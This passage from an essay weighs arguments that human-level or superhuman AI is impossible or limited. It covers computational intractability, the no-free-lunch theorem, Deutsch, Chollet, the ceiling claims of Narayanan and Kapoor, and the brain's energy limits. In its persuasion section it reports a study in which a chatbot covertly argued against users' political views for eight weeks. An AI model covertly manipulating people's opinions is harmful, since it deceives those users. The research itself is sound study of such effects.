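Defenders of this view could retreat to a narrower prediction, that machines will keep getting better at tasks such as mathematics and programming but make no progress at acting sensibly over long periods among changing people. Mathematics and programming have fixed rules and results that a computer can check, while the work of a diplomat or a parent has neither. If that happened, it would support the view that open-ended situations are special, but it would not prove that human-level machine intelligence is impossible.

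### A proof about learning from human behaviour

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a mathematical proof that no one could use machine learning to find a program for human thought in a realistic amount of time. They assume that human thought is a form of computation, and so that a machine could in principle reproduce it.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She has error-free samples of what people do in various situations and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Her task is as follows.

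*Given:* a number K and a way of sampling from a distribution D of situations and behaviours.

*Task:* find a program, at most K bits long, for an algorithm A that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here, s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in s. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like in s, choosing at random succeeds 1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better than that. Both δ and ε can be small, as long as they do not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

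The proof shows that a fast solution to this task would also solve a problem that computer scientists already believe to be hard, called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, each sample is a string of bits with a label, 0 or 1. Someone promises that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin toss. The question is which. Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could use it to answer the question:

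1. Feed the method the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
2. Test the program it produces on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program does clearly better than chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, using a conversion between problems that involves random choices. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, as with a completed sudoku. "Fast" and "quickly" here mean in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Dr. Ingenia's task therefore cannot be done quickly unless computers with access to random numbers can quickly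 solve every problem in NP. Nearly all experts think they cannot, but nobody has proved it.

Van Rooij and colleagues say that scaling up to situations of human complexity would consume an astronomical amount of resources. They say that any AI produced in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human only until someone tests it rigorously. They say the same about attempts to reproduce single abilities such as language or perception.

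### What the proof leaves out

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found the gap. The informal version of the problem defines D as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof allows D to be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof therefore establishes that no method can efficiently learn every pattern a computer can produce, which computer scientists already knew. The proof does not show that human behaviour is one of the hard patterns to learn.

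Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players make legal moves, and people who write English mostly follow its grammar. A learning method can exploit such regularities if it has a suitable inductive bias, meaning that its design favours the right kinds of pattern. The design of convolutional neural networks, for example, suits natural images.

Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing "behaving like a person" with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no machine can feasibly learn to label the photographs, yet neural networks have done this well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

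Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they gave Dr. Ingenia perfect data and a very low bar. But they also made her task harder by requiring a method that works for every distribution, not just the human one. The perfect data and low bar do not offset that requirement.

The hard cases in Hirahara's paper look even less like human behaviour because a standard technique from linear algebra quickly finds a rule that fits the data. The NP-hard problem is deciding whether a much shorter program would also fit. An engineer who had room to store the longer rule would have no trouble with these cases.

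Other patterns seem unlearnable at any program length, and good ciphers are designed to have this property. Someone could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour includes the output of ciphers, since people can encrypt by hand. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for this, and their written steps would make the procedure easier to learn. The training data may also contain ready-made code for it. If the key is secret and missing from the data, neither a machine nor another person can predict the result. He claims only that nobody has shown human behaviour to be unlearnable.

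If the argument were sound, it would seem to rule out human learning too. A child learns to behave like the people around her largely from samples of what they do, and the theorem is meant to cover every learning method. Defenders could say that evolution gave children a head start. It surely did, but that head start is an inductive bias, and anyone who allows for helpful biases in children must also allow for them in machines.

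Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem also conflicts with existing AI. Language models learn to predict which of tens of thousands of possible words a person wrote next, and they are right far more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues allow for success in trivially simple situations, but a passage thousands of words long is not one. Language models do make errors that no person would make, but this does not resolve the conflict, because the theorem was supposed to put even slightly human-like behaviour out of reach.

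Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, extends the point to evolution. Suppose that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems in NP have no fast solution, implies that no physical process can efficiently produce organisms with human-level language. Then either the conjecture is false or such organisms arose on Earth by an exponentially unlikely accident. This counts against the broader statement by van Rooij and colleagues that there is no way to automate the creation of minds, but it does not refute the theorem, because evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour.

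### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published AI-generated refutations of a famous conjecture about hard problems. The conjecture concerns 3-SAT, in which a formula consists of many clauses, each with up to three true-or-false variables, such as "a or b or not c". The task is to find out whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Trying all the possibilities for n variables takes about 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, says that every method needs at least 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms need only

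2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n, but that is enough to make the hypothesis false. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that a weaker conjecture from 1990 is still plausible. It implies that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in 2^(n^0.99) steps, or with any other power below 1. They show that many results that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis still hold under the weaker conjecture, with a tiny loss in the exponent.

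The algorithms also have no practical use. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a formula has to be before the proved running time beats the best older methods. After he made several improvements, formulas with as many clauses as variables needed about 2^420 clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. For formulas in general, he estimated 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

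None of this affects the proof by van Rooij and colleagues, because it doesn't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The proof assumes that some NP problems can't be solved in polynomial time, even by algorithms that use random numbers. This assumption is weaker because a problem can take far more than polynomial time without taking exponential time. The assumption is not about to be settled, and according to the June 2026 blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem*, complexity theorists have no viable approach to the question.

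The refutation does affect the claim that the time needed is "astronomical". We can't tell how long a task takes at a particular size just from knowing that it has no polynomial-time solution. A method that needs n^(log n) steps is not polynomial, yet it might be feasible for moderate n. Calculating actual quantities requires an assumption like the now-refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis or its weaker replacement. Even then, the bound can become much weaker when a 3-SAT formula is converted into an instance of the new problem. If a formula of size s becomes an instance of size s², for example, the framework of Brunner and colleagues rules out only running times of about 2^√L for inputs of length L.

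The episode is also a reason to be a little less confident in unproved claims that something is hard, since many researchers had relied on this one for over 25 years. But Guerzhoy's objection would stand even if someone proved P ≠ NP, because knowing that a family of problems is hard does not tell us whether a particular member is. His example is satisfiability, which is NP-hard in general but easy for formulas with only two variables per clause.

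### Uses that nobody can list

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue from biology in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). They start with affordances, the opportunities that an object offers to a creature with certain goals. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door. Nobody can list all its uses in advance, because new goals and surroundings keep creating more. Organisms find such uses all the time. The three argue that general intelligence requires this ability, and that an algorithm can never discover a truly new use because it can work only within the possibilities its designers built into it.

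No complete list of uses exists, but finding a new use does not require one, and people have no such list either. A program's possible outputs are fixed in advance, but this restricts it very little. A program that can print any English text of up to a million words has a fixed set of possible outputs, which includes descriptions of countless inventions that nobody has thought of. The human body, too, can make only a limited range of movements and sounds.

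AI systems already find uses that their designers did not foresee. In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI let simulated agents play hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" on it over the hiders' walls, which the researchers had not known was possible in their simulation. AI systems also find security holes, which let people use a program in ways its programmers never intended. Genewein and colleagues cite a system that found and confirmed nearly a thousand holes in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, through which a user could gain forbidden privileges. Roli and colleagues could answer that these are new moves in a world with fixed rules, but if materialism is true, the physical world has fixed rules too.

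Their deeper argument is that an organism has to keep itself alive, so things matter to it and its needs lead it to notice opportunities, whereas a computer has no such stake in anything. This may be an important difference between organisms and machines, but it limits performance only if a goal supplied by someone else cannot guide a search equally well. The hide-and-seek agents found their strategies with only a score to maximise.

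### Skill and the body

Hubert Dreyfus argued that expertise does not consist of rules. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart, a mathematician, described how a beginner follows explicit instructions while an expert sees what the situation calls for. To support this, they had the chess master Julio Kaplan play another master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers that he heard about once a second. Kaplan more than held his own, although the sums left him little chance to reason out his moves.

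Dreyfus was largely right about the AI of his time, which relied on handwritten rules. His conclusion applies much less to neural networks, which learn from examples and can respond to a chess position as a whole. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network that plays fast chess at grandmaster level without searching through future moves, which looks more like the way Dreyfus's expert plays than the way his beginner does.

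By 1992 Dreyfus had turned his attention to neural networks. He doubted that they would generalise from examples as people do unless they shared human needs and had bodies like ours. Landgrebe and Smith make the related claim that nobody could ever supply training data for practical intelligence, the know-how that guides most behaviour without conscious thought. That is too strong, because a robot can record its own movements and their results, and learn by trial and error in the real world or in a simulation. Collecting enough of this data may be slow and expensive.

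Unlike the arguments from non-ergodicity and intractability, an argument from the body would not rule out human learning, since people have bodies. But people with severe paralysis from birth can develop normal intelligence, and people born blind can talk sensibly about colour. These cases do not refute Dreyfus, because such people still have senses and needs, but they suggest that a mind can learn a great deal from limited interaction with the world. Language models are a more extreme case. They acquired many intellectual abilities without a body, probably because the people who wrote their training texts had bodies and described what they learned with them.

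The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes the more modest claim that researchers expect too much of AI too soon. *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) names four fallacies that lead them to do so. One is that intelligence is all in the brain, whereas Mitchell thinks human intelligence may be inseparable from the body, emotions and culture. Another is that what is easy for people is easy for machines, when walking through a crowd can be harder to automate than advanced mathematics. Mitchell does not conclude that human-level AI is impossible. If she is right, the buildability premise could still be true, but success at intellectual tasks would be a poor guide to how soon machines will do everything else people do.

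## The view that there is little room above human intelligence

Some critics accept that thought is physical and that machines could reproduce it, but doubt that machines could far exceed human intelligence. The technology writer Kevin Kelly and the psychologist Steven Pinker say that intelligence is not a single quantity, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. David Deutsch thinks people can already understand anything that any mind could, which leaves machines only the advantages of speed and memory. The AI researcher François Chollet has argued that most human intelligence lies in culture and surroundings, so a better brain would add little. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that trained people already do some important tasks about as well as anything could.

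### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Kelly argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium, that intelligence is not a single quantity. If it were, people could rank animals as different as a gorilla, an octopus and a parrot from least to most intelligent, and nobody can. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly expects AI to consist of many kinds of alien mind, each better than people at some things and worse at others.

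Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give a more careful version. Much like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in environments, but they see no principled way to weight the enormous number of possible goals and environments. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, and an equally plausible one might give it a very different score. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make.

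They are right that any single score depends on arbitrary weights, but people can often compare two minds without a single score. An adult does better than a three-year-old at almost every intellectual task, so the adult comes out ahead under any weighting that doesn't put most of the weight on the few exceptions. Superintelligence is usually defined as a machine far more capable than people across nearly all cognitive tasks, so the same kind of comparison applies. "Smarter than humans" is therefore meaningful, even though nobody can rank a squirrel against an octopus without a single scale.

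Kelly also predicts that no single machine will do everything better than people. He points out that two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class run faster, lift more and cut more precisely than people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI is built differently from brains. They may be right, but the comparison with physical machines is weak, because a crane's shape limits it to lifting, while a computer can change jobs by running a different program. A few remaining human strengths would also matter little if they were like our ability to recognize an image that a machine misidentifies. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves warn against reading much into such errors, since nobody thinks optical illusions show that people lack general intelligence.

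Pinker made a related argument in a debate that Aaronson (2022) published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* Scott Aaronson is a computer scientist who was about to spend a year working on AI safety at OpenAI. Pinker observed that whether a basketball strategy is intelligent can depend on whether the player wants to win or lose. He concluded that "there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and that there will be no superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets". In a second round, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic who doubts that one device could ever play music, keep a calendar, order food and do difficult calculations. The sceptic would be right that each job is hard but wrong to doubt that one machine could do them all.

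Events since then have supported Aaronson's view. In 2022 Pinker said that nobody was using the language model GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show off. Companies now use the same few models for both, and for programming, translation and mathematics. AI for some tasks, such as driving and predicting the shapes of proteins, is still mostly specialised.

People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor g. Pinker accepts that g is real, but compares it to a consumer magazine's overall rating for cars. Cars with better engines also tend to have better sound systems, but knowing this doesn't help anyone build a supercar. Language models show a similar pattern. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that a single component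 accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in dozens of models' scores on standard tests. Much of this probably reflects how much computing went into each model, and the tests were all text-based. Pinker is still right that such a factor explains nothing about mechanisms, but the finding counts against the idea that engineers must develop each ability separately, because whatever they did to improve one ability usually improved the rest.

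Pinker finally compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone can define "superpower" as flight, X-ray vision and great strength, and recognise it on sight, but no single physiology produces all of them. Aaronson replied that this is a claim about what is physically possible, not about whether the word makes sense. He asked about a being that exceeded the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. The human brain had to fit through the birth canal and run on the energy a body could spare, and it did not evolve to do abstract mathematics. Aaronson saw no reason to think such a brain was anywhere near the best possible.

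### The chess dispute

The AI pioneer Yann LeCun agrees with Kelly that human intelligence is specialised. On a podcast in December 2025, LeCun called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS" and said people seem general to themselves only because they can't see what they are unable to do. He said "we suck" at chess because people lack the speed and memory to explore many lines of play. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. No finite system can be best at everything, but Hassabis thinks the brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all.

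LeCun and three co-authors answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that what a brain could learn with unlimited time is irrelevant, because real people have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They say that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best human chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since it is no longer difficult to write a program that easily beats him.

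The two sides mean different things by "general", and either could be right in its own sense. But LeCun's argument gives no evidence that people are near the upper limit of intelligence. If the best player in history is poor at chess by any objective measure, human performance was a bad guide to how well chess can be played, and the same may be true of other tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues draw the same conclusion. They propose that researchers aim for AI that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people cannot. They object to the word "general" in "artificial general intelligence", and expect machines to become superhuman by specialising.

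### The no-free-lunch theorem

Critics of general intelligence often cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert proved in 1996. Suppose a learner has to sort objects into two groups. It has seen the correct labels for some objects and must guess the rest, and every possible way of labelling the unseen objects is equally likely. For each labelling that makes a particular guess right, another labelling, identical except for that object, makes it wrong. So every learning method gets 50% of the unseen objects right on average, the same as tossing a coin.

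The weak point is the supposition that all labellings are equally likely. If each object has ten yes-or-no features, there are 2^10 = 1,024 kinds of object and 2^1024 ways to label them, or about 10^308. Nearly all of these follow no pattern, so no method could learn them. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, make this precise in terms of how far a computer can compress data. Among all strings of a given length, the fraction that some program can shorten by k bits or more is at most

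2^(1−k).

Fewer than one string in 500,000 can therefore be shortened by 20 bits. Real data is usually far more compressible because the world has regularities, which a learner that prefers simple patterns can exploit.

Goldblum and colleagues tested how widely one such preference applies. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged the numbers into "images", and gave them to neural networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned well enough for the researchers to prove limits on how badly they would do on new cases. Even untrained language models with random settings were more likely to produce simple sequences than complicated ones. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a theoretical argument that if simpler problems are more likely than complicated ones, some methods are better than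 others on average.

Goldfeder and colleagues have a more practical argument for specialisation. A system that spreads limited energy over endlessly many tasks has almost none for each, and training a network on one task can make it worse at another. They conclude that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry. That may be good engineering advice, but it doesn't rule out superintelligence, because a machine could build specialist systems when it needs them, as people do for chess. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that large models already send different questions to different parts of the network.

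A stronger version of the theorem even counts against a human ceiling. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) quotes a result that there can be no cleverest learning machine, because for every learner some other learner can learn everything it can "and more besides". If human learning is computable, this applies to people too. But the improvement might be trivial, such as one extra pattern that nobody cares about, so the result doesn't show that there is much useful room above human intelligence.

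### Growth in one ability at a time

Chalmers's restatement of Good's argument avoids the dispute about a single scale, because it starts from one ability, such as programming. Let G(x) be how good a system x is at it, and G′(x) the highest level of the same ability in any system that x could create. Chalmers needs two assumptions. People can create a system that is better at programming than they are, and every increase in G brings at least a proportional increase in G′. If the first machine is 10% better than its makers, each generation can then be at least 10% better than the last. A hundredfold improvement takes

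log 100 / log 1.1 ≈ 48.3,

or 49 generations. The link to a second ability, such as scientific reasoning, can be indirect, since better programmers might write programs that are better at science without being better at science themselves.

Chalmers's argument doesn't require skill at programming and skill at science to be amounts of the same thing, so Kelly and Pinker's main point doesn't affect it. Its weakness is that it assumes proportional increases. Chalmers admits that one can always choose a different measure of the same ability, such as its logarithm, on which the increases are no longer proportional. The argument therefore needs a measure that matches what people mean by being much better at something. Returns may also shrink with each generation, which he regards as perhaps the most serious obstacle of its kind.

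### People as universal explainers

Deutsch accepts that AGI is possible but denies that it could be fundamentally more intelligent than people. He explained why to Dwarkesh Patel in the podcast episode *David Deutsch*. A brain, like any general-purpose computer, can run any program, subject only to limits of speed and memory. If someone builds a machine that thinks faster, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. If one mind has special circuits that another lacks, an artificial device could compute the same signals and pass them to the brain without those circuits.

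Deutsch argues against the idea, suggested by the astronomer Martin Rees, that some truths are beyond people in the way that quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes a passage from one of his books in which he replies that computers can make up for any shortage of speed or memory, as pencil and paper have for centuries. In his view, people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand any explanation that any other being could.

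Patel objected that, in one national survey, over a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and he doubted that they could invent quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, except for those with brain damage, these people have the right hardware but lack the right ideas and interests, and could learn if their circumstances changed enough. Patel found this hard to reconcile with studies of identical twins who grew up apart but had very similar IQ scores. Deutsch suggested that parents might be responding to some unknown trait that such twins share, which is possible, but he offered no evidence for it.

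*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* also makes a more basic objection that being able to compute something differs from understanding it. A person with enough paper could work through a superintelligent program by hand and understand none of it, like Searle in his Chinese room. At one operation a second, it would also take a person about 30 million years to do what a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s does in one second.

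Even if Deutsch is right, his conclusion is compatible with superintelligence defined by performance. He compares what minds could eventually understand, given unlimited time and any hardware they choose to add. A machine that understood in an afternoon what a person would need a thousand years to understand would be the person's equal in Deutsch's sense, but far superior in practice. People who caught up by connecting themselves to the same hardware would also be superintelligent.

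### What speed and memory alone would achieve

Aaronson asked Pinker to consider a machine that simulates Albert Einstein, neuron by neuron, at a thousand times normal speed. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. In a year it would think whatever Einstein would have thought in a thousand years of peak health. Aaronson added similar simulations of von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, able to work together, and asked whether they would not quickly dominate the world's intellectual life.

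Pinker replied that speed helps little in searching an exponentially large space. If each additional bit of complexity doubles the number of possible theories, a thousandfold increase in speed allows a blind search to reach theories only ten bits more complex, since 2^10 is about a thousand. Success therefore depends on knowing where to look. Aaronson answered that the simulated Einstein would, by assumption, know this as well as the real one did. His answer is sound for any problem that Einstein could have solved with more time, but Pinker's point still applies to problems that Einstein could not have solved even in a thousand years.

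Experiments limit speed in another way. Suppose a fraction f of the time a project takes goes on experiments that nobody can hurry, and machines do all the rest s times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

If s is 1,000, a project that spends half its time on experiments goes only twice as fast. It goes about ten times as fast if experiments take a tenth of the time, and about 90 times as fast if they take a hundredth. Kelly calls the failure to see this "thinkism". In his examples, no amount of thought about the existing literature would reveal how cells age or produce a working fusion reactor in a day. The argument is a good one about medicine, but it hardly applies to mathematics or software, where nearly all the work is thought and where AI has recently advanced fastest. A clever scientist may also need fewer experiments, which lowers f.

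Memory can matter as much as speed. LeCun attributes human weakness at chess to limited speed and memory, the two limits that Deutsch treats as superficial. If LeCun is right, improving both is enough to turn a poor player into one that no human can beat.

### Chollet on culture and surroundings

In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, Chollet argued that a brain is only one part of intelligence, and that the rest lies in a body, an upbringing and above all a civilisation, with its books, tools and habits of thought. People ten thousand years ago had much the same brains as people today but could do far less with them. He thought a superhuman brain in a human body in today's world would probably achieve no more than a smart person does. He claimed that people with an IQ of 170 are no more likely to make a great impact in their fields than people with an IQ of 130.

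Culture clearly matters, but so does the brain. Researchers have raised chimpanzees in human homes and taught some of them sign language. The chimpanzees learned a number of signs, but no chimpanzee came close to the language of a three-year-old child in similar surroundings. Chollet's claim about IQ also looks doubtful. A long-running American study followed children who scored in the top 1% on mathematics tests at about 13. The top quarter of this group later earned more doctorates and patents than the bottom quarter, so ability kept making a difference far above the average. But the human range is narrow, and nobody can be sure that the trend continues beyond it.

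His argument is even weaker when applied to machines, which can start with humanity's accumulated knowledge and learn whatever their copies discover. MIRI made this point in reply to Cegłowski's similar argument about civilisations.

Chollet's later work moved from arguing that brains matter little to measuring how well a system learns. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had. He designed ARC, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a new rule from a few examples. Language models at the time could solve almost none of them. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on a held-out set, and 88% with much more computing. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), an invited talk at a machine learning conference, Chollet said that large-scale pretraining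 had stopped improving true generalisation and that the field needed harder tests. He then released ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games without instructions. Fast Company Middle East reported at the launch that people could master the games but most AI systems could not.

He thinks machines can reach the human level, and in 2025 he co-founded a company, Ndea, to build AGI. But he doubts there is much room above that level. In a post on X he compared improving intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller. In his view, a learner can get only so much out of a given amount of experience, so improvements make less difference as it nears that limit. He thinks smart people are fairly close to the limit, though he grants that machines will be faster and have better working memory and recall.

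A given set of observations can surely teach only so much. Nobody has measured how close people come to that limit outside a few laboratory tasks, and the puzzles Chollet chose are easy for people. People need thousands of games to become good at chess and are notoriously bad at learning from tables of statistics. It would be odd if they learned about as well as possible from every kind of evidence.

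### Tasks with a ceiling

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more testable claim in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that machines are far better than people at chess, but think few important tasks are like it. In many other tasks, they argue, chance limits how well anyone can do, however intelligent, and trained people are already near that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

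The evidence on persuasion has mostly gone against Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter most here because donors give something up, while people who agree with an argument in a survey do not. But giving to charity is far from acting against one's own interests, since many donors are glad they gave. The results therefore don't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction, but they do contradict the broader idea that expert persuaders are close to the limit.

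Other experiments show that AI's persuasive effect depends heavily on the method. Yamil Velez and two colleagues, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), studied 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks it had moved their opinions by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved them by 21 points. The small covert effect is reassuring about one kind of manipulation, but no human persuader attempted the same task, so it is not evidence that people are as good at it as AI. The large effect far exceeds what ordinary campaigning appears to achieve. Joshua Kalla, one of Velez's co-authors, and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in 2018, and their best estimate of the effect of American campaign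 contact on voters' choices in general elections was zero. The two figures are not directly comparable, because canvassers have a harder job than a chatbot whose users have agreed to take part in a study.

In forecasting, Narayanan and Kapoor have a better case. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the available evidence makes an event's probability q and a forecaster says p, the expected score is

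q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Only the second term depends on skill. For an event with a 70% probability, a perfect forecaster can expect a score of 0.21, and a forecaster who says 60% can expect 0.22. When chance plays a large part, even a big improvement in judgement hardly changes the result.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). The institute calculated then that, if models kept improving at the same rate, they would match the superforecasters in about November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. An AI system from the British company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in a public tournament on the forecasting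 site Metaculus in the summer of 2025. These results predate the much stronger models of 2026, so they are better evidence of the trend than of what AI can do now. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows for AI matching the superforecasters, so AI would have to beat good human teams clearly and repeatedly to refute it.

The floor in the formula can also move, because q depends on what a forecaster knows. With satellites, faster computers and better models, a five-day weather forecast is now about as accurate as a one-day forecast was in 1980, when forecasters could have blamed chance for the difficulty of predicting five days ahead. An AI system that read every local newspaper in the world might similarly find evidence about an election that human forecasters never see.

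### How to recognise a ceiling

The clearest way to establish a ceiling is to prove what perfect performance would be. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues did this for draughts (checkers) in 2007, when they showed by computer that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Marion Tinsley, the best human player, had lost fewer than ten games in 45 years. So at draughts one person came close to the limit, and no machine could have beaten him often. Nobody has such a proof for chess, but programs can beat every human champion, so people were well short of the limit there.

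Few real tasks allow a proof, so researchers have to look at whether performance stops improving. A single flat curve is weak evidence of a limit. In a 2025 experiment with about 26,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues compared short political messages from 24 language models and found that the largest models were barely more persuasive than much smaller ones. In a later study, they found that a conversation with an AI was 40 to 50% more persuasive than a static message, so the limit applied to short messages and not to persuasion in general.

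It would be more convincing if systems of very different designs all levelled off at the same score, and stayed there when given more computing power, information and freedom in how to do the task. The test itself must not cause the levelling off, as it does when everyone approaches 100% or when the answer key contains mistakes. In forecasting, the best AI systems and the best human teams would also have to arrive at nearly the same probabilities for the same questions, and events would have to happen about as often as those probabilities implied. If they disagreed and one side was consistently more accurate, the other could still improve.

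A ceiling on accuracy at each task would not limit how quickly or cheaply a machine could work, or how many tasks it could do well. Narayanan and Kapoor compare machines with people who have trained for the task being tested, but no one has trained for all of them. A machine that equalled the best specialists in every field would therefore have a wider range of expertise than any person.

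## How close the brain is to physical limits

Even if most tasks allow far better performance than people achieve, the brain might be close to the best that any physical system can do. Whether it is depends on the measure, because a brain could use energy very efficiently and still be slow, small and inefficient at learning. Energy use, speed, size and learning efficiency therefore need to be considered separately.

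### The energy of a synaptic event

Computation has a minimum energy cost. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release heat of at least

E = kT ln 2,

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10^−23 joules per degree. Erasure turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. Physics does not let the difference between them simply vanish, so it ends up as extra disorder in the surroundings. At body temperature this Landauer limit is about 3 × 10^−21 joules.

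The brain runs on about 20 watts. It has roughly 10^14 synapses, the junctions where a pulse from one neuron acts on another, and each passes on a pulse about once a second on average. The energy per event is therefore about

20 / 10^14 = 2 × 10^−13 joules,

or some 70 million times the Landauer limit. Nobody knows the number of events precisely, so the ratio could be ten times higher or lower. Eliezer Yudkowsky has cited a gap of about six orders of magnitude as a sign that evolution left a great deal of room for better thinkers.

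The calculation assumes that all 20 watts go to synaptic events. William Levy and Victoria Calvert broke down the brain's energy use more carefully in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (2021). They found that computation in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses only about 0.1 watts. By computation they meant a neuron combining its inputs. Communication, which includes sending pulses along nerve fibres and releasing the chemicals that cross synapses, uses about 3.5 watts. The rest escapes as heat when cells turn glucose into usable fuel, or goes to upkeep and other parts of the brain.

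Levy and Calvert still calculated that a neuron computes about 10^8 times less efficiently than physics would allow. They measured computation differently, so the near match with the simple sum is partly luck, but a better account of where the energy goes does not close the gap. It does show that the brain has to economise on messages between neurons. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* uses the 35-fold difference to argue that the visual cortex should represent an image with a few very active neurons, since involving many neurons means spending energy on many messages.

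### Cannell's defence of the brain

The blogger Jacob Cannell thinks, in *Brain Efficiency* (2022), that comparing a synaptic event with erasing one bit understates what a synapse does. A synapse multiplies the incoming signal by the strength of the connection, much as an artificial neural network multiplies an input by a weight. It does this with an analog quantity, the number of charged particles that cross a membrane, which is noisy.

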